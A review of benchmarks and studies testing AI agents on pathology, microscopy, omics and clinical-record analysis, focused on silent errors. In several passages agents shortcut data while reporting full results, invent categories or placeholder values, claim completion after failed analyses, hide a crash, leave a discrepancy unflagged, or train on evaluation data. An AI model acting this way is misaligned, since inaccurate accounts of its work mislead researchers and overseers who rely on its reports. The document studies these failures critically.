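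Ambiguous wording in the request may be part of the cause. The request is for features from an image using CONCH, but it doesn't specify whether to include CONCH's projection step, which changes the values but not the length of the feature list. The test results don't identify the cause, and a wrong setting of this kind is only one possible cause.

The biomarker task is the only one of the six that ends in a medical finding. For patients with bowel cancer, the tool receives survival data and maps of the probability of each tissue type across their slides. It also receives a list of known biomarkers and a formula for the candidate biomarker, such as the fraction of muscle. It must return a p-value and a hazard ratio, which is the factor by which the biomarker multiplies the rate of death or another event. The two test calls use the fractions of stroma and tumour.

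ToolMaker's tool ran and returned the right types of number in all three set-ups, but the p-value was wrong in both calls each time. OpenHands had the same result in the three set-ups where its installation worked, one of which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All twelve p-values from the two agents' six tools were therefore wrong. The unit tests do not check the value of the hazard ratio.

Wölflein and colleagues had used every repository successfully themselves, so the tasks were possible, but such uniform failure across models suggests that the request may be ambiguous. Agents had to determine whether the biomarker was significant and whether it was independent of the known ones, but could report only one p-value. A survival model that contains only the new biomarker tests its significance, while one that also contains the known biomarkers tests its independence, and the two p-values usually differ.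 An agent could therefore have made a defensible choice that the benchmark counted as wrong. A researcher who received one of these p-values would have had no sign that another reading of the request gave a different number.

A tool can also depend on the example input in the request. In a protein-analysis task in TM-Bench, ToolMaker's tool failed one test call whose input contained a masked position, because the example input had none. When Wölflein and colleagues added a masked position to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every call. The equivalent in pathology would be an agent trying out a tool on a slide with a recorded scale and a laboratory then using it on slides without one.

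Results for individual tasks also vary between set-ups. ToolMaker's MUSK tool passed with GPT-4o alone but failed when the prompt included the paper summary. OpenHands built a correct CONCH tool but failed to install UNI when it had no summary. With the summary, it succeeded on UNI and failed on CONCH. Chance probably explains much of this variation, so the difference between five correct pathology tools and four means little.

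KatherLab has since moved its tasks to a successor, *ToolArena*, which the documentation for *ToolMaker* (2025) describes as having significantly more tools than TM-Bench. Each ToolArena task comes with tests and a human-written reference implementation, but the benchmark's documentation gives no scores for newer models. Today's agents would very likely install the software more reliably. However, the reference implementations are public, so a newer model may have seen them in training, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar code.

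Every TM-Bench request also names the software to use, so the agent doesn't have to choose a method. Wölflein and colleagues describe a poor choice by AIDE, an agent for machine-learning engineering. When asked to classify pathology images, it trained a standard image network, whereas a computational pathologist would have used a pathology foundation model. AIDE's program would still run and produce predictions, so only someone who knows the field would notice the problem.

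### Answering questions about slides

NOVA has to make these kinds of choices. Vaidya and colleagues gave it 49 tools that each do one job, such as finding tissue, outlining nuclei, computing features or training a slide-level model. Unlike TIAgent, NOVA writes ordinary Python around its tools and can create new ones when it needs them.

The team tested it on a benchmark called SlideQuest, whose 90 questions fall into four groups:

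- 25 on slide files, such as reading the resolution, switching between magnifications or measuring the tissue
- 25 on cells, such as counting nuclei by type and calculating densities
- 25 on small regions of tissue, such as classifying them with a foundation model
- 15 on whole slides, such as making a diagnosis, training and testing a classifier, or finding similar slides

A computational scientist and a pathologist reviewed every question. Each question specifies the format of the answer file, and a program compares the contents with the reference answer, allowing a margin of error that depends on the task. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1. Vaidya and colleagues ran every question three times because language models' answers vary between runs.

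With GPT-4.1, NOVA averaged 0.477. The same model averaged 0.269 without NOVA's tools and instructions, and 0.154 when it could run its code only once. The next table shows NOVA's scores by type of question, with and without the 49 tools. The scores for tissue regions are approximate because they are calculated from the overall average and the scores for the other three groups.

| Type of question | NOVA with its tools | NOVA without them |
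|---|---|---|
| Slide files | 0.777 | 0.537 |
| Cells | 0.323 | 0.152 |
| Tissue regions | about 0.33 | about 0.22 |
| Whole slides | 0.472 | 0.439 |

The questions about slide files were the easiest, which Vaidya and colleagues attribute to what language models have already learned about reading such files. NOVA still lost more than a fifth of the marks on these questions, which include some about a slide's resolution.

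The low score for cells has a different explanation. NOVA often chose the right tools but lost marks because HoverNet, the model that outlines and classifies the nuclei, made mistakes. Even a correct program would have lost marks if it used HoverNet. The scores therefore reflect both errors in the code and errors in the models it calls, so the overall 0.477 is not the share of programs that were correct. Reviewing only the code would not reveal HoverNet's mistakes, but looking at the outlined nuclei might.

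On whole slides, NOVA scored zero on 42% of the questions. Its overall average was 0.472, so it averaged about 0.82 on the rest, which means an answer was usually either mostly right or worthless. The tools hardly helped here, perhaps because the difficulty lies more in designing the experiment than in any single step. The 15 questions took an average of 31 hours to run, so repeating the analysis as a check would be slow for a user.

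Vaidya and colleagues also let the agent look up the documentation of open-source pathology software and build its own tools from it. With GPT-4.1, this gave an overall score of 0.337, almost the same as the score of about 0.33 that the table implies without this help.

A newer model, GPT-5, improved only some scores. It raised the whole-slide score from 0.472 to 0.551 but took 47 hours, and it lowered the slide-file score from 0.777 to 0.708. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did best on whole slides. With 15 to 25 questions per group, differences of this size may be partly due to chance. All of these models are now well behind the best, and the results give no reason to think later models couldn't score higher.

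### How NOVA's answers went wrong

Vaidya and colleagues manually reviewed every question on which NOVA scored zero in all its runs. They sorted the causes into limits of the tools, limits of the surrounding software, failures to use the tools or data provided, and fabrications by the language model. Several of these failures produce silent errors.

The most common problem with the surrounding software was a cap on the number of operations a program could perform, meant to stop programs from running forever. Long analyses of cells and tissue regions hit this cap even when the code was correct. The agent often responded by rerunning the analysis on part of the data, which gave an incomplete or wrong answer.

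Suppose this happened with the lymphocyte density of the breast tumour. A slide with 10,000 tiles exceeds the cap, so the agent uses the first 500. If the software lists tiles by position, these all come from one edge of the tissue, which may have far more or far fewer lymphocytes than the middle. The agent still reports a single density in cells per square millimetre. Users would learn that it ignored 95% of the slide only if they read the code or a report in which the agent disclosed the shortcut.

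NOVA also overused try/except, a Python construction that lets a program do something else when an error occurs instead of stopping. Programmers use it to handle expected problems, such as a missing file, but NOVA used it to skip data that it could have recovered. A slide that will not open would normally stop the program and prompt a correction. When try/except is used to skip the slide, the program finishes normally without it.

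Sometimes a tool and a question used different names for the same types of cell or tissue, and the model left out some relevant types and added made-up ones. An invented category in the right format can look like a measurement and may be harder to spot than a missing one. In other cases, NOVA recalculated a value that a tool had already supplied or rewrote a function it already had. Often this only wasted time, but sometimes it led to a wrong answer.

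This review covered only questions that scored zero in every run, so it left out partly right answers and questions that NOVA got right in one run and wrong in another. Those cases could be more dangerous in practice, because a user who tries an agent once and gets a good answer has little reason to suspect that the next run will differ.

### Completing a whole analysis

ACP-Bench, from July 2026, is the most recent of the three tests and the closest to how a researcher might use an agent today. It appears in *Evaluating Agentic Harness Systems for Autonomous Computational Pathology* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Agents receive a high-level goal and must turn it into a workflow that runs and records its steps, without making medical claims that the evidence doesn't support. Of the 41 tasks, 24 concern biomarkers, 10 prognosis and 7 morphology, the visible form of the tissue.

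Lin and colleagues tested nine models in three groups of general coding harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Open Code), which they adapted to pathology. They collected 369 complete trajectories, or records of everything an agent did during a task. That total equals nine models times 41 tasks, so each model seems to have attempted each task once, in one harness. If so, a difference between two models' results could come from their harnesses or from luck.

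The scoring covers how the agent carried out the workflow, how accurate its diagnostic results were, and whether it stayed within the limits of what it could claim. Experts settled the judgments about the process, and pathologists validated the safety review. Scoring the process can reveal problems that comparing answers would miss. For example, an agent might guess a biomarker's status correctly after its analysis had failed. That answer would get full marks on SlideQuest, but an expert who reads the trajectory can see that nothing supports it.

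The agents were better at starting a workflow, understanding the task and reporting a diagnosis than at running the tools and revising the workflow when something went wrong. They were also weaker at what Lin and colleagues call result binding, which presumably means linking each reported result to the tool output it came from. They rarely achieved formal end-to-end completion.

Reporting was among the agents' better skills, so a well-written report is weak evidence that the computation behind it took place. By contrast, the wrong p-values in TM-Bench came from code that did run, so somebody could trace them.

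Some of the difficulty comes from the length of the task. If a workflow has ten steps and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will complete all ten only 35% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can fix mistakes it notices, but the calculation shows how an agent can do well at each step and still rarely complete the whole workflow. The test predates models released in the second half of 2026, which may complete more of the tasks.

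### How many clean-looking outputs are wrong?

A researcher usually notices when an agent crashes or returns an empty file. To decide whether to accept a result without review, they need to know how often an output that looks fine is wrong. Of the three, only TM-Bench has published results that allow a rough count.

ToolMaker built 18 pathology tools, one for each of six tasks in three set-ups, and all 18 ran without crashing. Two of them, both for MUSK, returned output of the wrong length or type. Of the 16 that returned output of the right length and type, five gave values that matched the reference, four gave values that did not, and seven had no test of their values. Nearly half of the nine tools whose values were tested were therefore wrong in a way that neither an error message nor a format check would have revealed.

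This sample is far too small to give a general rate. Three of the four wrong tools come from the biomarker task, whose request was ambiguous, and the models are two years old. The count does show that an agent can get past crashes and format errors and still produce wrong values. As agents get better at installing software and fixing errors, wrong values may make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes, because the retry loop removes the other kinds first.

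An average score like SlideQuest's cannot be converted into such a count, because a zero may mean either that the agent ran out of time, which the user would notice, or that it returned a precise but wrong density, which the user might not. These cases can be told apart in ACP-Bench, but only because experts reviewed the agents' trajectories.

The tests also cover the errors from the previous section unevenly. TM-Bench's value tests for CONCH and UNI could catch wrong normalisation constants, swapped colours or wrong output settings. They use ready-cut tiles, so they can't detect a wrong scale or slide level. SlideQuest includes questions about resolution, magnification and physical areas. A fourfold error in density would exceed almost any margin of error, but a smaller one might pass.

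Errors in linking patients to their records are harder to find with either benchmark. In TM-Bench's biomarker task, the request supplies a table that matches patients to files and names the columns for survival time and events. A person has therefore already matched the identifiers and chosen the outcome, two steps where errors can occur. The task could still expose an agent that mishandled the survival data, but the test shows only that the p-value is wrong, not why. For the STAMP classifier, the agent must link slides to a clinical table and train on the result, but no test checks the classifier's predictions.

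SlideQuest and TM-Bench also depend on reference answers that people worked out in advance. A researcher who asks an agent a new question has no such answer. If the agent returns a p-value of 0.03, the researcher can't tell from the output whether the agent belongs with the five tools that were right or the four that were wrong.

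## How do agents fare on microscopy, omics and clinical records?

Tests of agents in neighbouring fields are larger or more recent than those in pathology, and these fields share parts of pathology's analysis pipeline. Microscopists also outline and count cells. Researchers in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and similar molecules, also run long chains of programs on large files. Clinical researchers fit the same survival models.

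### Microscopy

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 16 tasks built from published biological studies. The agent receives a study's raw images and a request worded as a biologist would put it, then chooses its own method and software. The team compares the agent's output files with the study's own results and gives an outcome score between 0 and 1. They ran six agents with the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, three times per task, then ran two of those agents with other models, also three times per task.

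In one task, the agent has to outline every nucleus in ten images of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, five from human kidney and five from human pancreas. Across the seven combinations of harness and model in the second part of the study, the average Dice coefficient ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. This coefficient measures how much two sets of pixels overlap and is 1 when they match exactly. Agents also did well on other routine two-dimensional tasks. On two cell-outlining tasks and one cell-counting task, the best of the six agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96, and none scored below 0.56.

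These results apply only partly to pathology. Each tissue image is 512 pixels wide at 0.275 microns per pixel, or about 141 microns, roughly the size of one tile. The task therefore doesn't test whether an agent can find the tissue on a slide, read the right level or link the slide to a patient.

Dice also compares pixels, while a lymphocyte density depends on the number of cells. If a program merges two touching nuclei into one, the Dice score hardly changes but the count falls by one. In the counting task, which used fluorescence images of neural cells, the same seven combinations scored from 0.39 to 0.83. The highest score came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheapest model in the study.

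The hardest tasks added a third dimension or a time axis. In one, agents had to measure how pores re-form in the nuclear membrane after a cell divides, and none of the six agents averaged more than 0.19. In another, they had to count protein clusters inside nuclei in three dimensions, and none scored above 0.05. Other models raised the best scores only to 0.25 and 0.10. No human experts attempted the tasks, but Pan and colleagues assume that experts could score nearly 1.

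Pathologists mostly work with thin, flat sections of tissue that no longer changes, so these low scores are weak evidence about pathology. Agents also did well on some tasks with a time axis. Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged 0.97 at tracking bacteria through 800 frames.

An expert in image analysis wrote a detailed protocol for each task, and the team gave it to one agent with two different models. The average score rose by 0.01 or less, but scores on individual tasks rose or fell a lot. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the protocol raised the bacterial tracking score from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the cell counting score from 0.83 to 0.42. A pathologist therefore can't assume that a more detailed request will produce a better answer.

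Scores also varied between identical runs, by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent-task pairs. Differences between repeated runs accounted for six times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of agent. When each agent was judged by its best run on every task, five of the six came within 0.04 of one another, whereas their worst runs differed by 0.18. So the agents could do much the same things and differed mainly in how often they failed. This unreliability is likely to carry over to pathology because it doesn't depend on the kind of image. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, are also among those Lin and colleagues adapted for ACP-Bench.

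### A sound procedure with a wrong result

Pan and colleagues also gave each run a process score for how the agent had worked. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each run's code, logs and figures and answered 49 to 75 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent chose a method that can separate touching objects. A cell biologist independently reviewed 20 of the runs and agreed with the model on 87% of the questions both had answered. The model was somewhat lenient, passing 27% of the items the biologist had failed.

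The process score poorly predicted whether the result was right. Its correlation with the outcome score was 0.29, which fell to 0.09 when the team removed the runs with outcomes near zero. The biologist's own process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcome score. Five of the runs the biologist reviewed had outcome scores below 0.1, yet the biologist gave them process scores between 0.74 and 0.82.

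In one example, CopilotJ, an agent that operates the image-analysis program Fiji, had to count protein clusters in 27 three-dimensional images of human cells. The cells carried one of three versions of a protein that causes a brain tumour, and the original study had examined how two mutations change the clustering. CopilotJ saved a copy of each image overlaid with the outlines it had drawn, so that someone could inspect them. Its last validation step counted 1,609 nuclei, and it then reported that the analysis was complete, with 1,609 nuclei quantified and all 27 images processed.

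The agent's final table contained 266 nuclei, while the reference analysis had found 2,062. The validation step had counted the nuclei in an intermediate result, and no step compared that count with the final table. The nuclei in the table were also so large that the program must have merged neighbouring ones. The 27 pictures would have shown this, but the agent never looked at them.

The error reversed the biological conclusion. In the reference analysis, the unmutated protein formed an average of 36 clusters per nucleus, and the two mutants formed 23 and 12. CopilotJ's corresponding figures were 94, 199 and 29, so the first mutation appeared to double clustering instead of reducing it. The run received a process score of 0.71, which counts as sound, and an outcome score of 0.

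This failure could easily happen in pathology, since it doesn't depend on the data being three-dimensional. An agent could report that it had processed all 2,845 slides of a breast cancer study but deliver a survival table with only 400 rows.

Codex failed the same task in a different way. It found 1,572 nuclei and ranked the three versions of the protein correctly, but it counted an average of 1.2 clusters per nucleus for the unmutated protein, a thirtieth of the reference value. Its rule accepted isolated dots and discarded the dense groups that made up most of the true count. Codex had set the rule's thresholds once and never compared them with the images. Its process score was 0.87 and its outcome score was 0.02.

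An agent's closing message is also a poor warning of failure. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code, Codex and Biomni, an agent designed for biology, had 11 runs that delivered files but scored below 0.1. Ten of these ended with a message claiming that the work was complete. Running time was also little help. Runs that scored below 0.1 took longer, with a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5. But when an agent's three runs on a task differed, the longest was the best in only 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

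### Omics

Most BIABench tasks ask for one main result. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild the results of a whole study, step by step, from its raw data. It covered 138 results from 20 published studies, most of them on gene activity. One such result is a table of how often each gene was read in each sample. The tasks specified which tools, settings and comparisons to use, so they didn't test whether agents could design an analysis.

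GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models, reproducing on average 48% of each study's results. Three others reached 46% or 47%, and the weakest reproduced none. Each model attempted each study only once, so gaps of one or two points between models mean little.

The pass mark of 0.80 is strict. A program scores a table, for example, on whether its rows, columns and values are right, then multiplies the three scores. A table that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85 gets 0.77 and fails. Koch and colleagues chose this mark after experts had rated 25 results from one model. Those that kept the main biological meaning of the original scored 0.80 on average, so some of them must have scored less. The 48% may therefore understate how many results a biologist would accept.

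Agents did worst on results furthest from the raw data, but the decline was not steady. Averaged over all models, they reproduced 30% of the results that came directly from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. Second-step results build on first-step ones, yet agents reproduced them more often. One possible reason is that a first-step table has to match the original in scale, while a later list of genes that differ between two groups can still match despite an error that affects every sample alike.

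The amount of data mattered more. Agents reproduced 34% to 37% of the results in studies with up to 100 gigabytes of raw data, but only 10% in larger ones. A pathology study may exceed 100 gigabytes with ten large slides. However, each run had to finish within 24 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, so the time limit may explain part of the drop.

A language model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed all 260 attempts and labelled what had gone wrong, using ten categories. The table lists a possible pathology equivalent for each category and whether a user would be likely to notice it.

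| Failure category | Possible equivalent in pathology | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment setup failure | The software for reading slides never installs | Yes |
| Premature termination | The agent stops before fitting the survival model | Usually |
| Repetitive retry loop | The same failing command runs for hours | Yes |
| Inefficient analysis | The program processes tiles one at a time | Yes |
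| Output format violation | The file has the wrong column names or units | Sometimes |
| Input misinterpretation | The agent confuses two patients' slides | Rarely |
| Wrong method substitution | An ordinary image network replaces a pathology foundation model | Only if the agent discloses it |
| Method misconfigured | The right model receives tiles at the wrong scale | Rarely |
| Incomplete data | The density comes from 500 of 10,000 tiles | Rarely |
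| Synthetic or placeholder output | Slides that fail to open receive an invented biomarker status | Rarely |

Premature termination and retry loops were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts. Misconfigured methods were less common in the lowest-scoring attempts, probably because an agent has to get partway through an analysis before it can misconfigure a method. These patterns are only partly consistent with silent errors making up a growing share of errors as agents improve, because incomplete data and invented values were also more common in the lowest-scoring attempts.

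Some analyses were sound but failed because they were in the wrong format. In three studies, Claude Opus 5 broke the format rules, for instance by using its own column names instead of the requested ones, which the grading program then treated as missing. When Koch and colleagues excluded those three studies for every model, Opus 5 rose from seventh place to second.

None of the tasks involves images, so the success rates don't apply to pathology. Agents would probably fail in the same ways there, though, because a pathology pipeline is also a long chain of programs.

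### Clinical records

Pathology benchmarks test the end of that chain least, where a measurement is linked to a patient's history. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, studied this stage with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the records of 7,802 eyes. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated the eyes with injections for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The reference values came from a published analysis of the same data, with its code.

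The team asked the agent to propose research questions, to plan and run an analysis from a clinical aim, or to run an analysis that the team had already planned. They tried each request three times in each of three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork), which have different degrees of independence. Of the 27 runs, 18 included an analysis, and 17 of those finished it.

Pathologists could use almost the same code. They would replace the time until an eye reaches good vision with the time until a patient dies, and the eye's initial vision with a biomarker measured on a slide. They would still use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the concordance index and the Cox model, which is the standard regression for survival times and produces hazard ratios.

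The agent was reliable at several stages. Two graders gave its research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, though only 3.0 for novelty. It chose suitable statistical methods in all nine of its own analysis plans. The Kaplan–Meier median time to good vision varied only from 2.03 to 2.04 years across completed runs. The numbers in the agent's written summaries matched its logs in nearly every run.

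The code was less reliable. In seven of the nine runs that started from a clinical aim, the agent analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because it wrote "greater than" where the reference code used "greater than or equal to". The missing 184 eyes were about 3% of the total, too few to change the median, so a correct median did not show that the agent had selected the right patients. In a cancer study, the same error could exclude everyone who died on the first day of follow-up.

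When Wu and colleagues supplied a plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. But all eight made a different error by including the number of injections in the Cox model, even though the plan included an instruction to leave it out and the reason why. An eye that takes longer to improve receives more injections along the way, so the number partly reflects the outcome. The number of chemotherapy cycles would cause similar trouble in a cancer study, because patients have to survive long enough to receive them.

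The reference hazard ratio for initial vision was 1.434, so every five extra letters on the eye chart raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. Four of the eight runs gave values between 1.219 and 1.264, which is 12% to 15% too low. The other four were within 0.004 of the reference, even though their models contained the same forbidden variable. Comparing the hazard ratio with a reference value would have caught only half of the faulty models.

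One of the eight runs also produced a concordance index of 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference. In that run, the agent wrote its code in Python instead of R and divided the follow-up into 83,088 rows, while the reference had 35,949. A reader would probably take the higher index as a sign of a better model. The same run reversed the direction of another association, so better initial vision appeared to shorten the time an eye kept good vision. In its summary, the agent called this paradoxical but still presented it as a finding.

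Some results were right but easy to misread. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter rather than per five letters. The equivalent five-letter ratio is about 1.44 (1.075⁵), so a clinician used to that scale would think the effect was far smaller.

Good plans did not reliably lead to good code. The most precise plan treated vision as a continuous measurement, but the agent's script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then corrected the script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. The most detailed plan excluded the number of injections, but the code included it, giving a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. These cases show that someone who has approved a plan still has to check the code, though nine plans are too few to show that planning makes no difference.

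In separate sessions without the data, the model gave the correct published figure of 5,978 eyes from memory. In the analysis, it reported the 5,794 that its own code had produced and did not flag the discrepancy.

Wu and colleagues found that the reference analysis also violated the Cox model's assumption that a hazard ratio stays constant over time, and that it ignored the link between records from the same patient. None of the original runs tested the assumption. When the team later asked for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. An agent that matches published results may therefore be repeating their mistakes. Ignoring the link between records is an easy mistake to make in a pathology study with several slides per patient.

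These results come from one model and one dataset, and people had already cleaned the data. *FedAgentBench* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on data that still needed cleaning. The researchers added stray files, duplicates and wrong labels to 201 collections of medical images, 20 of them from histopathology. Agents had to clean the data and match the different names hospitals use for the same diagnosis. The best of the 24 models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.6, could automate several stages, but they struggled when the steps depended on one another and the user had only implied the goal.

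### Random variation and repeated error

Repeated runs in BIABench often disagreed, while those in the eye study often made the same mistake. This is probably because a language model picks each piece of code according to its probability. Runs diverge when several options are about equally likely and agree when one is much more likely than the rest, even if that option is wrong. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues attribute the 184 missing eyes to the model's tendency to write a strict inequality when nobody specifies the boundary.

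Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured random variation most thoroughly. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on the AUC scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Although the task did not involve tissue, researchers also train classifiers on tables of numbers when they work with slide features.

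The seven highest-scoring runs all broke the rules on data. They were among ten runs, out of 312, that either trained on the file meant for evaluation or calculated features from the cases they were supposed to predict. A researcher who ran an agent many times and kept the best result would therefore have tended to select a run with data leakage.

Average scores can hide how much single results vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of general programming, ran 32 test cases five times each with the same model. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) reports the same pattern for 20 laboratory protocols with three runs each. A pathologist analysing a single study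 gets one of these varying results rather than the stable average.

Agents can also all fail at the same task in different ways. Every agent did badly at counting protein clusters in BIABench, but CopilotJ found 94 per nucleus and Codex found 1.2, so anyone who saw both numbers would have known that something was wrong. In the eye study, all six runs in Chat and Code mode that started from a clinical aim made the same error and arrived at 5,794 eyes, which would have looked like confirmation. Repeating an analysis can therefore expose random errors, but not errors that every run shares.

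Vague instructions can lead runs to different results or to the same error. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents tried to reproduce a published social science study that left four choices about its sample undocumented. Different runs made different defensible choices, and their sample sizes varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. In the eye study, an unstated boundary led to the same wrong number in most runs. Stating the criteria largely fixed that error, but stating that the number of injections should be excluded had no effect.

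The two patterns can occur together. All eight runs with a supplied plan made the same error of putting the number of injections into the model, yet their hazard ratios ranged from 1.219 to 1.436. The error's effect on the result depended on how the agent had written the rest of the code.

Repeated errors could do more damage to a body of research than unrelated ones. If two hospitals analyse their patients with different faulty code, their results will probably conflict, and someone may look for the reason. If both use the same agent and it drops the same kind of patient both times, the second study will seem to replicate the first.

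## Can vetted tools and automatic checks replace the expert?

An expert who reviews every analysis repeats much of the same work. The normalisation constants for UNI and the correct way to count censored patients do not change between studies, so experts could build them once into tools that every later analysis uses. Programs could then check the rest, such as whether the final table has as many patients as the study. If this worked, a few days of expert time would cover thousands of analyses, and two hospitals using the same agent would both run correct code rather than make the same mistake.

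Human researchers also make more coding errors than one might hope. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites an audit of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. The audit found substantive coding errors in 26 of them, although 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. The errors included duplicate observations and wrongly coded treatment variables, which are much like the repeated patients and reversed outcomes that can spoil a pathology study. Tools and checks could therefore replace the expert without being perfect, as long as they let through no more errors than the expert would.

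### Analyses built from a fixed catalogue

TIAgent, which produced the lymphocyte density map for a breast tumour, builds its analysis from entries in a fixed catalogue instead of writing free-form code. One agent works out the aim of the request, and another breaks it into operations and picks the settings and models. The user can read this plan and ask for changes. A third agent matches each operation to a catalogue entry. An ordinary program then connects the entries, checks that they fit together and that their settings are consistent, and runs the resulting workflow. If the check fails, a repair agent tries to correct the workflow.

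This design rules out some silent errors. The agent can't invent a function, and it can't skip converting coordinates between slide levels if the catalogue's own code does the conversion. But it can still choose the wrong operation, or the right one with the wrong settings. A program can reject a negative scale, but 0.5 microns per pixel would pass the same check even on a slide where it is wrong, because it is correct for other slides.

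Rao and colleagues used 90 tasks to measure how often this happens, five for each of 18 types of operation. Each task asked for a single operation, and the team had built the correct workflow for each by hand. Fourteen language models each attempted every task once, producing 1,260 workflows. The best model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, got 96.7% of its workflows fully right.

A valid workflow can still be wrong. All 90 of GLM-5.2's workflows ran and used the right operation, but only 84 (93.3%) had the right settings. The other six would have reached the user without an error message. The next table gives the number of workflows for five of the models, calculated from the published rates.

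| Model | Ran | Fully correct | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 71 | 42 | 29 |

On these tasks, a laboratory without an expert would have been safer with the weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B, than with GLM-5.2. GPT-OSS-20B failed 21 tasks, but a user would have noticed every failure because none of the faulty workflows ran. GLM-5.2 failed only six tasks, but all six failures would have gone unnoticed.

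Real analyses have several steps, and TIAgent's plan for the lymphocyte density had six. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.967 and its errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.967⁶, or about 0.82, so nearly one analysis in five would contain an error. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, about two-thirds of the faulty analyses would fail to run, so about 6% of all analyses would run but be wrong. With GLM-5.2, the chance of six correct steps is only 0.66, and the 34% of analyses with errors would all run.

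The true rates could be better or worse. The errors may be concentrated in fewer analyses, because a model that misreads a request can get several steps wrong at once. But the 90 tasks did not test whether a model can decide which steps an analysis needs. Rao and colleagues are still working on a test of multi-step workflows, and they demonstrated the lymphocyte analysis on a single slide. A user who reads the plan might also catch a wrong setting, but only if they know the right one, which amounts to expert review.

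*CellDX AI Autopilot* leaves the agent fewer choices about how to process the images. HistAI, which built the platform, has already cut more than 66,000 slides into tiles and computed their features with one foundation model, so an agent can't pair a model with the wrong preparation step. The agent also has written instructions to confirm that every slide has features and not to train a classifier on fewer than 20 samples per class.

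The drawback is that a mistake in the shared features would affect every user. For example, HistAI took its tiles from the 20× level of each slide. If the width of a 20× pixel differs between two scanners, the difference affects every classifier on the platform. A pathologist would be unlikely to notice, because other rules keep technical details of the model out of the descriptions users see.

### Agents that matched or beat experts

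The broadest evidence from pathology comes from PathLab, which turns a plain-language request into a workflow by combining prepared modules. *Democratizing and accelerating AI-driven pathology research through agentic intelligence* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 12 public datasets. The tasks were to classify tissue regions, classify whole slides, outline structures and predict survival. On all four, PathLab was non-inferior to expert implementations, which normally means it was not worse by more than a set margin. It also rejected requests incompatible with the data before running anything. In user studies, domain experts who could not program used it to design, run and evaluate their own analyses.

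This strongly supports skipping case-by-case review, at least for standard tasks. PathLab also reached an AUC of 0.98 on lung cancer slides from an external cohort, which would be unlikely if its pipeline had learned only features specific to one hospital. But non-inferiority compares only scores, and the faulty version of Hernandez and colleagues' breast cancer pipeline would have passed as non-inferior to the corrected one on their main dataset. Public datasets also tend to come with slides already matched to patients and outcomes already coded, so they seldom test those steps.

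Brieflow-auto applies a similar idea to optical pooled screens, a kind of microscopy experiment. Researchers alter different genes in a large pool of cells, photograph the cells, and read a short genetic barcode in each one that identifies the altered gene. In *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026) let an agent operate Brieflow, an existing pipeline for these data. The agent may adjust settings within ranges the developers chose, but it may not edit the pipeline's code, change a quality threshold, guess a fact that only the researcher knows, or retry after an unfamiliar failure. Scripts record which stages are complete, because earlier runs failed mainly when the agent lost track of this.

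The team had the agent reanalyse the images from five screens that people had already analysed by hand. The agent obtained 3.8% to 39.2% more cells with a confident match to a single gene. As Di Bernardo and colleagues point out, this measures yield and not accuracy. Cells matched to the wrong gene also count, so more permissive settings could also raise the number. The agent's analysis also had a larger share of barcode readings that matched the list of known barcodes in the two screens where both analyses recorded that share. That makes permissive settings a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

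The agent then analysed a drug screen that Brieflow's developers had not planned for, with a different microscope and experimental design. The team lists 11 sets of changes that the pipeline needed. Six of them addressed problems that had raised no error. One program, for example, added up whole columns of a plate when it should have summarised each well. A quality check or an audit found all six, so checks can catch silent errors. But the developers had designed the checks from long experience of how Brieflow fails, and they also reviewed the agent's proposed fixes and reworked those that did not fit. A pathology toolkit that experts vetted with one scanner's files could likewise fail on another's without raising an error.

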